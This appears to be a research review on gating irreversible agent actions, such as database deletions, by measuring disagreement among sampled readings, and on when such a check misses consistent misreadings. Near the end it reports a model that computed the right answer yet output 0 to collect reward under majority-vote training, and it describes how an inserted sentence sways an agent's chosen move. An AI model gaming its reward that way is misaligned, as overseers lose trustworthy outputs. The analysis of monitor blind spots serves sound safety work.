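The second row matters most for the gate, since "delete `staging_old`" and "delete `staging_v1`" differ only in an argument. GPT-4.1 told such calls apart in about 94% of pairs. Some of the remaining 6% may not be mistakes, because two different arguments can mean the same thing, as "NYC" and "New York" do. On 30 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the model matched their labels 96.7% of the time.

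In the third row, GPT-4.1 called every pair of different tools contradictory. That is correct if no two of those calls had the same effect, but a judge that always separated different tools would get the same score, so the check doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would recognise when two different tools make the same deletion. In the first row, it failed to match 2.4% of identical pairs. Grouping ten identical calls takes nine comparisons with the first one. If the errors were independent, at least one comparison would fail about 20% of the time (1 − 0.976⁹), and a unanimous set of readings would look split. The harness can avoid this by merging calls with the same syntax tree first and sending only the remaining pairs to the judge.

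The choice of judge may also explain why Ye and colleagues had such poor results with entailment. Abichandani and colleagues found 95% to 98% agreement between GPT-4.1 and four other general-purpose models, but only 41.6% between GPT-4.1 and DeBERTa, a small model of the kind that Kuhn and colleagues used for text.

Even a good judge needs to know how fine a distinction matters. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Their method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the question probably needed only the year. With agents, the order of actions can also make agreement harder to measure. Abichandani and colleagues describe two runs that both book a hotel and a flight, but in opposite order. A step-by-step comparison finds two contradictions, although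 both runs reach the same result.

Many of these problems shrink if the harness prompts the model only to pick the database the user wants deleted from the server's own list of identifiers, since exact matching is then enough to compare answers. This works only when the doubt is about which object the user meant, because a doubt about scope, such as whether "clean up staging" covers the backups, has no ready-made list of answers.

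### From groups to a score

Suppose the harness has grouped ten readings, and seven choose `staging_old`, two `staging_v1` and one `staging_2023`. Semantic entropy multiplies each group's share *p* by −log₂ *p* and adds up the results:

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

A bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss, and the maximum for three options is 1.58 bits. (The Paris figures above use natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers for the same spread.)

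A simpler score is the share of readings in the largest group, which the earlier nine-out-of-ten rule used. Another is the proportion of all pairs of outputs that agree, which Perrier and Bennett (2025) suggest in *Agent Identity Evals* for comparing an agent's outputs across equivalent prompts. With ten readings, there are 45 pairs to compare.

| Split of ten readings | Entropy (bits) | Largest group | Pairs that agree |
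|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 / 1 / 0 | 0.47 | 90% | 80% |
| 8 / 2 / 0 | 0.72 | 80% | 64% |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | 1.16 | 70% | 49% |
| 5 / 5 / 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 44% |

The scores differ on which of the last two rows is more doubtful. Entropy is higher for 7/2/1 because it has three live options, while the other scores rate 5/5 as worse because no option has a majority. The choice of score makes no difference for a strict gate. With ten samples, requiring nine to match has the same effect as setting an entropy limit anywhere between 0.47 and 0.72 bits. The choice matters when a gate allows more disagreement. The size of the largest group then seems the more natural measure, since the decision is whether to carry out one particular action.

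None of these scores accounts for what would be destroyed under the rival reading. A single sample that differs from the rest counts the same whether its reading is that the user meant another unused database or wanted to keep all three.

### Separating doubt about the user from other doubt

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, adapt the idea of Hou and colleagues to separate doubt about the user's goal from a lack of facts. Their system, PROUR, uses the result to decide whether an agent should ask the user or look something up. It takes the measurement in three steps:

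1. The model writes one plausible interpretation of the user's goal. It does this five times, and no run has access to the others.
2. Under each interpretation, the model proposes four next actions, each a tool with its arguments. Software discards invalid calls and merges duplicates into one list of candidates.
3. The model scores every candidate under every interpretation, according to how probable it would be to write that call. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, give a probability distribution over actions for each interpretation.

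This takes 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 model calls for one decision.

Write *p*ₖ for the distribution under interpretation *k*, *p̄* for the average of all *K* distributions, and *H* for entropy. The total uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = [*H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ₖ)] + average of *H*(*p*ₖ)

The part in square brackets is the disagreement between readings. It measures how much knowing the right reading would narrow down the action. The last term is the doubt that remains within a reading, after the model has settled what the user wants. Three simple cases with two possible actions, A and B, show how the parts behave:

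| Case | Total | Between readings | Within readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the readings lead to A and half to B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Every reading is split evenly between A and B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Every reading leads to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete `staging_old` or `staging_v1`. In one case, half the readings of the instruction take "old" as part of a name, and half take it to mean the version that the team just replaced. Only the user, or some record of what the user wanted, can settle that. In another case, every reading is that the user wants to delete whichever database no service still uses, but the agent doesn't know which one that is. It can find out by checking the connections. Simply resampling the next action would produce the same even split in both cases.

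If the user meant B, the third case is a self-consistent error: both parts are zero and the gate lets the call through.

Some cases mix both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose half the readings favour each database, but under every reading the agent is equally likely to delete at once or to list the open connections first. The total is 1.5 bits, with 1 bit within readings and 0.5 between them. The readings are as far apart as in the first case, but the disagreement has halved because both lead to the same cautious step half the time. If every reading began with that step, the disagreement would be zero. This is acceptable while the agent is only looking, since the readings don't yet affect what it does, but the harness must measure again when the agent is about to delete, because the earlier score could be badly out of date.

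The split also depends on how specific the readings are. The prompt that Li and colleagues use tells the model to infer the goal without assuming information that the user hasn't provided. That is sensible for an assistant, but it could produce five versions of "I want to delete the old staging database", none of which identifies the database. The model's choice of database would then vary under every reading, and the ambiguity would be counted in the second term, as if the agent were missing a fact. This is another reason for a gate to require readings specific enough to determine the next action.

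Hou and colleagues caution that, in their original version, the remaining term represents the model's lack of knowledge only if ambiguity in the input is the sole source of irreducible uncertainty. An agent's choice may also vary because two actions are equally good, and then neither a question nor a lookup would help.

The raw numbers don't carry over from one model to another either. Li and colleagues tested cut-offs for their two terms on labelled decisions and chose 0.25 and 0.20 for one model but 0.20 and 0.08 for another.

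### How much can a few samples miss?

The gate can also miss a rival reading by chance. If the model would choose `staging_v1` in 10% of runs and `staging_old` in the rest, the probability that five independent samples all choose `staging_old` is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten samples it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The true entropy is 0.47 bits, but the gate would measure zero whenever all the samples agree.

A gate that allows one dissenting reading misses more rival readings than one that requires unanimity. Under the nine-out-of-ten rule, the call goes ahead if the rival appears at most once, which happens 74% of the time when the rival's share is 10%. Seeing the rival at least once with 95% probability would take 29 samples at that share and 299 at a share of 1%.

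Samples can all agree even when the model has a second reading of the instruction. If the model gives a rival reading 26% of the time, ten samples will all miss it about one time in twenty. Ten matching readings are therefore good evidence that the model has no close second choice, but weak evidence that it has no second choice at all. With five samples, a rival reading that the model gives 45% of the time, nearly half, would be missed just as often.

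Alternative readings may often be rare among sampled tool calls, because a fixed set of functions leaves less room for variation than free text does. Ye and colleagues found that sampled calls formed an average of 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4 for answers to general-knowledge questions. The average probability of each token was 0.97 for calls and 0.71 for answers. In one of their examples, every sample included an argument that didn't belong, `year=1882`. The samples differed only in their quotation marks, so exact matching would have counted them as different without detecting the error.

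If a provider exposes probabilities, using them to score actions can recover some of the information lost by counting how often each action appears. PROUR scores an action under all five readings even if it appears only once among the 20 proposals, so the action's weight doesn't depend on how often it was proposed. If the possible targets are already known, as with three databases on a server, the harness could score each one directly, even if the model rarely proposes it.

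This shortcut works less well for models that reason at length before they answer. By the time such a model names a database, its reasoning has usually settled on one, and the probability of the name reflects that chain of reasoning. The harness has to sample the reasoning again to find out whether another chain would have led to a different database.

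## Does disagreement between samples predict a wrong action?

Measuring disagreement between samples helps only if a model's samples disagree more often when it is about to make a mistake. Several studies have found that they do, but that disagreement predicts mistakes only moderately well. Most of these studies used clear requests, where the model's mistakes had little to do with misreading the user. There is much less evidence that disagreement reveals a misread instruction.

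These studies usually report AUROC, the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen wrong output as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. For a gate with a fixed threshold, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong calls that the gate pauses and the share of correct calls that it lets through. The rates assumed in earlier examples, 60% and 90%, average 0.75, which is close to what researchers have measured for errors in general.

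### Single tool calls

Ye and colleagues took their requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test that pairs each request with some functions and a known correct call. A simple request is to find the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5, using the one function supplied, which calculates it. Harder requests come with functions the model doesn't need, or require several calls at once. Eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, attempted 1,000 of these requests. The researchers treated each model's most probable output as its answer, drew ten more samples, and checked how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

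They also added requests that the supplied function could not satisfy, such as asking for the area of a triangle when the only function calculates body mass index. The right response to these requests is to make no call, so every call a model made was wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight models.

| Score | Based on | Answerable requests | Unanswerable requests added |
|---|---|---|---|
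| Likelihood, meaningful parts of the call only | One output | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood of the whole call | One output | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by syntax tree | Ten samples | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by exact match | Ten samples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | An extra prompt | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the output | One output | 0.61 | 0.49 |

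The likelihood score is the probability the model assigned to the tool call while writing it. It did slightly better than comparing ten samples, with about a tenth of the compute. A plausible reason is that samples of a tool call are so often unanimous. All unanimous calls get an entropy of zero, but the likelihood score can still rank them.

The gain from grouping by syntax tree was only 0.01 to 0.03 on the eight sets of answerable requests, and zero on the two sets that included unanswerable ones. With 30 samples or a higher sampling temperature, the grouped score performed as well as the likelihood of the whole call on the answerable sets, but it was still clearly worse on the other two.

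These differences are small, since the standard error for a single model was about 0.03. They also shrink in the part of the ranking that matters most to a gate. On a measure limited to the 30% of calls with the most doubt, the grouped sampling score did slightly better than the likelihood of the whole call, at 0.43 against 0.40. The choice may therefore depend on whether token probabilities are available. Many providers of leading models hide them, but a harness can sample from any model, and counting the samples in each group did as well as weighting the groups by probability.

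Even the best score in the table would cause many unnecessary pauses. If the harness held the 30% of calls that were most doubtful by this score, accuracy among the remaining calls would rise from just under 92% to 96% on the simple requests. Out of 1,000 calls, the 300 pauses would stop a little over 50 of the 80 or so wrong calls and about 250 correct ones. On the hardest requests, accuracy would rise from 79% to 86%, and the 300 pauses would stop about 110 of 210 wrong calls.

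Nearly all of these requests had one correct answer. A model that got the triangle request wrong had filled in an argument badly or picked the wrong function, rather than misread an ambiguous request. Even the unanswerable requests were clear about what the user wanted. The study therefore tests whether disagreement reveals errors in general, and applying its figures to misread intent is an inference. Its models were also small, and each request took a single turn, with no server to inspect before the call.

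### Agents that look things up first

An agent usually takes several steps before it commits to anything, and repeated runs can diverge at any of them. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question required combining facts from different documents, and the agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer.

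Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the ten runs produced for each question, and classed questions with one or two sequences as consistent and those with four or more as inconsistent. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy, after controlling for question difficulty. A negative correlation means that more sequences were associated with more errors.

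| Model | Accuracy overall | Consistent questions | Inconsistent questions | AUROC | Correlation, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | −0.49 |

Every model did much worse on questions where its runs varied, but difficulty could cause both the variation and the errors. To check this, Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average success of all four models. Among the 132 easy questions, the accuracy gap between questions with consistent runs and those with varied runs shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since Claude got more than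 90% of the easy questions right whether or not its runs varied.

This control may be too strict. The difficulty estimate includes each model's own results, so controlling for it removes some of the effect Mehta wanted to measure. A harness also has no correct answers to use in estimating a request's difficulty, so disagreement would be useful to it even if it only indicated difficulty. But a hard instruction can be clear, so if disagreement mostly indicates difficulty, a stability gate will often interrupt users to ask about something they have already specified.

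The signal, measured by AUROC, also weakened steadily as model accuracy rose. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the figures are somewhat inflated because Mehta reports the consistency measure that worked best for each model. But if the pattern holds, disagreement will be less informative in the stronger models of late 2026 than in any of these four.

Mehta also tested a rule that resembles a gate, in which the agent answers only when three runs agree. For Claude, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.8%, and the agent answered 61.8% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, the rule would withhold about 38 answers, of which about 11 would have been wrong and 27 right. GPT-5 and Llama also reached 87% to 88%. Gemini barely improved, from 72.2% to 73.4%, although counting action sequences predicted errors better for Gemini than for any other model. Its runs presumably often took different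 routes to the same wrong answer. A gate that compares only final readings would miss these errors, as it would any error that a model repeats on every sample.

Taking the majority answer of three runs, with no option to hold back, gained at most two points in any model. That supports using disagreement to trigger a pause instead of choosing the action by majority vote. Mehta found that agreement on the agent's second action predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, close to guessing, which is a reason to compare the agent's conclusions instead of its early steps.

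### Asking the model how sure it is

A single question about confidence would be much cheaper than ten samples. Mehta had three of the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, on 100 of the questions, and compared the ratings with the consistency of five runs:

| Model | AUROC of consistency | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
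| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Stated confidence did about as well as guessing, and adding it to the consistency score did not help. In the function-calling study, too, the model's own judgement did worse than both sampling and likelihood.

Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in longer tasks. They followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only at late stages. This could matter for a gate, because an agent that inspects a server before deleting anything will tend to reach its irreversible calls late.

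These results come from different tasks, and the likelihood score has been tested only on small models making single calls, so they don't show which signal works best everywhere. They do consistently show that a model's general statement of confidence is a poor substitute for sampling. They provide less evidence about narrower questions such as Matsnev's, where the model rates how incomplete the request is rather than how likely its answer is to be right.

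### The tool or its argument?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separately measured variation in the sequence of tools and in their arguments, which the count of action sequences combines. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding a contact, scheduling a meeting and adding up the value of some stock. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, so the agents mostly followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently.

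Only variation in tools predicted failure. Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences had a similarity score of at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when the score was lower. The correlation between matching arguments and success was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, since agents often phrased a search differently or wrote a date in another format.

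That conclusion would be dangerous for a gate before deletions. In the example of the three databases, six of ten readings gave `staging_old`, three gave `staging_v1` and one gave `staging_2023`. If each run made one call to the same deletion tool, with the name as its only argument, the similarity of the tool sequences would be 1.00. The match between arguments would be only 0.40, because 18 of the 45 pairs of runs name the same database. The danger is entirely in the argument, so a monitor that compared only the choice of tools would detect no disagreement.

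The study could not have detected this danger. None of its ten simulated tools deletes anything. The closest is a tool that sends email, where a wrong recipient would be serious. But the overall score combines the recipient's address with the wording of the message. The score also counts "Alice" and "alice" as a mismatch, even if the lookup ignores capital letters. Harmless differences like these could easily hide a few important ones.

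The scoring also built in some link between tool variation and failure. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so a run that skipped one both failed and lowered the similarity score. The scoring did check a few important arguments, such as the date of a meeting, but the study doesn't report whether variation in those arguments predicted failure.

A more useful measure for destructive calls would compare only the arguments that determine what the call affects. For a deletion, these are the object's name, any pattern that selects several objects, and options such as whether to save a final snapshot. The gate could ignore differences in comments or log messages. The study neither tests this measure nor provides evidence against it.

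### Rewording the request

For a paraphrase probe to work, agents should keep their choice when someone rewords a clear instruction and change it more often when the instruction leaves something open. Existing studies mostly address clear instructions.

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues suggests that models handle rewording of clear requests fairly well. The average loss of under five points, mentioned earlier, combines four kinds of change whose separate results vary more. When only the user's request was reworded, 20 of the 21 models scored between one point higher and five points lower, with a typical loss of about two. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 8.5 points, but with 199 requests the margin of error on each score change is about nine points, so that loss could be due to chance. Typos lowered scores more, by 3 to 13 points. In one of the audited examples, a typo changed the names of a patient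 and a doctor, and a probe that introduces typos could also change the name of a database.

Results are less stable for open-ended instructions. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, and gave them prompts like "Do what you want." They then tested four rewordings of the open-ended prompts on two small models in four workplaces, running each combination ten times.

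The general type of behaviour stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. Llama 3.1 8B kept producing files with no useful content, and Qwen2.5 7B mostly read the records and wrote nothing. But the rates changed a great deal. In the education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. A paraphrase probe there would have changed whether the agent stated this need, even though every version gave it the same freedom.

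Some of these swings may not be due to wording. In the governance scenario, Llama produced a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 80% to 100% under two rewordings. But when the researchers later repeated the original prompt verbatim, the rate was 100%. Anyone who had compared only the first batch with the rewordings would have attributed the increase to the new phrasing, even though it also occurred without it. A paraphrase probe therefore needs fresh baseline runs, because old ones may no longer describe the model.

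### One inserted sentence

Changes to the context can move a model much further. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small grid drawn in text to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at various points, made it choose one of four moves, and recorded the probability of each.

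At 240 of these points they added one sentence to the model's reasoning, stating that its second-favourite move was the correct one. They then looked at the 201 cases where this was not the move the model had originally gone on to make. How often the model switched depended on how strongly it had favoured its original move:

| Probability of the original move | Switched after the added sentence |
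|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

The goal was fixed and visible throughout, so none of this can be doubt about what the user meant. When the model gave its move a low probability, it may have been unsure which move was best. But when it gave a move a probability of at least 0.95 and still abandoned it more than half the time after a single unsupported sentence, suggestibility is the better explanation. An agent choosing between databases might behave the same way. If a note saying "the correct one is `staging_v1`" changes its choice, that could mean the instruction was vague, or just that the agent believes what it reads.

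The added sentence also differed greatly from a proper perturbed-context probe, because it made a claim about the right answer and appeared in the model's own reasoning, which the model has some reason to rely on. The neutral sentence, which changed the choice 9.6% of the time, is a closer match. If a gate ran ten independent probes with that rate, at least one would change the choice 64% of the time, and two or more would 25% of the time. A rule that requires nine of ten to match would therefore pause a quarter of clear calls. The rate for a finished decision could well be lower than 9.6%, because the researchers often interrupted the model before it had settled on a move.

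As a control, the harness could run the same probe on an instruction that names the database in full, which could help to separate doubt about meaning from suggestibility. If the agent switches away from a named database as often as from "the old staging database", its switching is not evidence that the instruction is ambiguous. It also matters which database the agent switches to. An agent that is unsure what "old" means should move between databases that fit the word, while a suggestible one might accept the database that the team created yesterday.

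The same study also supports the earlier suggestion to sample new reasoning for each reading. Okcu and colleagues took partial reasoning from one position on the grid and attached it to a prompt showing another position. The model mostly followed the attached reasoning. It gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had originally led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt.

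### Does disagreement track ambiguity?

The most direct test of the gate's assumption would be to label instructions as clear or ambiguous and check whether disagreement distinguishes the two. Yagubyan's study partly does this, because four of its 19 tasks were deliberately underspecified, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these tasks, the match between arguments averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the others, and the similarity of tool sequences was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Ambiguity affected the arguments more than the choice of model did.

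So agents do vary more when an instruction leaves more open, as the gate requires, but it is hard to set a threshold based on this difference. Argument match was 0.77 on clear scheduling tasks and 0.65 on clear tasks that involved looking up contacts and emails. That gap is nearly as large as the one between clear lookups and ambiguous requests. A threshold strict enough to catch most ambiguous requests would probably also stop many ordinary lookups. Comparing only the arguments that identify an object might reduce this overlap.

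The ambiguous tasks were also ambiguous in a different way from "delete the old staging database". Someone who asks for help preparing for meetings would be happy with several kinds of help, so the scoring accepted more than one approach. Samples could therefore disagree without any of them being wrong, whereas deleting two of the three databases would be wrong, and the user could not recover them.

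UnderSpecBench, the DevOps benchmark by Ji and colleagues, would allow a better test because it grades how clearly each instruction names its target. A researcher could sample ten readings of each version of an instruction and measure how well disagreement among them predicts whether the agent changes the wrong object. For the gate to work, disagreement would have to stay low when the instruction names the target and rise as the name gets vaguer. Disagreement might not rise if one candidate looks so plausible that the agent chooses it in all ten samples.

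## When does a model agree with itself and still misread the user?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing methods detect self-consistent errors, which a stability gate misses because the model repeats them on every sample. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more samples. A wrong answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched its meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any differed.

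They then built a test set for each kind of error, with the same number of wrong answers in each, and checked how well four methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The table gives the range across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
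|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's text | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing, largely because self-consistent errors are by definition those on which the samples agree, while samples of a right answer sometimes differ. The results for the other three methods are more informative, because those methods don't compare samples and still did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. The classifier held up best, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

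Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If misread instructions follow the same pattern, a gate that pauses the agent when its readings disagree will catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

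### How common are consistent errors?

Newer models also make many of their errors consistently. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, mostly from professional exams, along with variants that reworded the question, reordered the options or added irrelevant text. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent across the variants. Requiring perfect agreement barely reduced the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong, from 5.2% at the usual threshold to 5.05%.

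Low-agreement answers in this study were still wrong more often than high-agreement ones, about 34% of the time compared with 6%. A gate that held every low-agreement answer would have paused about 10% of all answers and stopped 40% of the errors, and one pause in three would have been justified. Earlier examples assumed that samples disagree on 60% of misread calls, so a gate would have missed more errors on these questions than in those examples.

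*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a much higher error rate on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Students in a computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the question runs, and in 48% of those the agreed answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but when Ding repeated the comparison with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement without higher accuracy. In a smaller check on Claude models, Opus 4.7 agreed with itself most, but Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate.

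### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

The GPT-4.1 models answer without a long chain of reasoning, unlike most models that now run agents. The effect of reasoning is hard to isolate by comparing different models, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, and its weights, prompt and sampling settings were the same in both.

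The study's main measure is the collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is the sum of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) over all distinct wrong answers, divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose the user meant `staging_v1`, but six of ten readings name `staging_old` and two name `staging_2023`. The index for the eight wrong readings is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7) = 0.57. It would be 0.43 if they split evenly between the two names, and 1 if all eight named `staging_old`.

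The index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on:

| Questions | 8B model, off → on | 32B model, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

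Some of these differences are uncertain on their own, so the main evidence is that they all point the same way. Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the questions it still gets wrong are probably harder. To allow for this, Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left.

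But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and voting among samples can fail only where the model isn't mostly right. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the main mathematics set, taking the majority of eight answers corrected about a quarter of the errors made with a single answer, whether or not the models reasoned.

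This would leave fewer misreadings overall, but a gate could catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reasoning cuts misreadings from 50 to 18 per 1,000 calls, and the share of those misreadings on which samples disagree falls from 60% to 40%. The number that get past the gate falls from 20 to about 11, so users are better off. But the gate stops about 7 misreadings instead of 30, and it may interrupt as many correct calls as before.

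### Is a default reading like a repeated error?

All these experiments use questions with a fixed answer. They are relevant to instructions only if a model can repeatedly misread an instruction in the same way, as it can repeatedly give the same wrong answer to a question.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such favourites explain why wrong answers agree. For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate how often a model gives each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a held-back batch. In five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement among wrong answers. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on the science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics,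 where differences between the students' prompts may account for the rest. Agreement on wrong answers therefore mostly reflects a stable preference on each question.

A default reading could also lead a model to misread the user consistently. A model that takes "old" to mean oldest by date would choose `staging_2023` in every sample, even if the user meant the database the team had just replaced.

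Unlike a science question, an instruction may have no single right answer for a model to learn, because users can mean different things by the same words. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who type "delete the old staging database" mean the oldest by date, and 30 mean the one that the team replaced. A model that always chooses the oldest by date will misread 30 of them, even though its samples agree every time. For this instruction, disagreement between samples would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so it would predict the model's errors no better than chance.

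Instructions may be easier than science questions in another respect. A model that gets a science question wrong may not know the fact, whereas a model that always reads "old" as a date could still recognise, if prompted, that the word has other meanings. Its samples would then show less of the ambiguity than it could report.

The error rates are unlikely to carry over to agents, because researchers choose exam questions for their difficulty and most instructions to agents are probably easier to understand. But the same pattern appears in software work. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models try to fix 50 real reported bugs five times each. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and failed the project's tests every time. The same happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

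One of these failures was a clear case of misread intent. The report described a library that silently converted a certain kind of data, and the accepted fix was to remove the conversion. On all five runs, Claude instead took the task to be adding a warning about a future change while leaving the conversion in place. GPT-5 made the same mistake on all five of its runs. Warning users before changing behaviour is common practice in software, so both models seem to have followed a sensible default that didn't match what the maintainers wanted.

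The wider figures are weaker evidence about misreading, because an agent can understand a bug report and still write a fix that fails. Mehta shows that an agent's failed fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, but any two attempts at the same bug would probably share some code.

Agents also don't always fail in the same way. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared repeated runs by tool-using agents and found that pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 on one measure of similarity, while pairs of failed runs scored only 0.40. One exception was a small Qwen model that handled airline bookings and never solved 31 of its 50 tasks. Its consistency predicted success worse than chance would. Trusting consistency therefore seems most dangerous where a model often fails, which is also where users most need a warning.

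### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers may also reward agreement directly, since users want an agent that behaves the same way each time. Abichandani and colleagues trained small Qwen models to lower their Recursive Semantic Divergence, the measure described earlier of how much two runs of an agent differ. Although the reward did not depend on whether the agent succeeded, average progress on the tasks improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by half a percentage point to nine points. The speed of progress also varied less in seven of the eight.

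A likely reason is that the agents were already fairly competent, so their most common behaviour was often the right one. The gains are uncertain because the tests were small, with only eight tasks per benchmark for half the models. The comparison also excluded any task where one of the compared models made no progress, so it would have missed cases where training turned occasional success into constant failure. In one airline task that was included, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while the runs became more alike.

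Training that rewards agreement between readings could weaken the gate even if it improves average performance. In the earlier example, the model chooses `staging_old` in only six of ten readings, so the gate pauses. Training could raise the six to ten, and the samples would then no longer show that the instruction is vague. The model would have improved if the user meant `staging_old`, but if the user meant `staging_v1`, it would be wrong every time and the gate would no longer pause the call.

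Research on training with majority votes supports this concern. This method rewards the model for each sample that matches its own most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the most common answer towards certainty, whether or not it is correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model was trained this way on competition mathematics, agreement rose much faster than under training on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. It worked out the right result in its reasoning, then gave 0 anyway and earned the full reward.

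Training a model on its own majority votes doesn't always entrench its mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that wrong majorities became correct about three times as often with this training as with resampling alone. The model can apparently improve on one question by learning from others where its majority was right. But the paper also found that the training mainly makes single samples more reliable, so disagreement may shrink even when accuracy rises.

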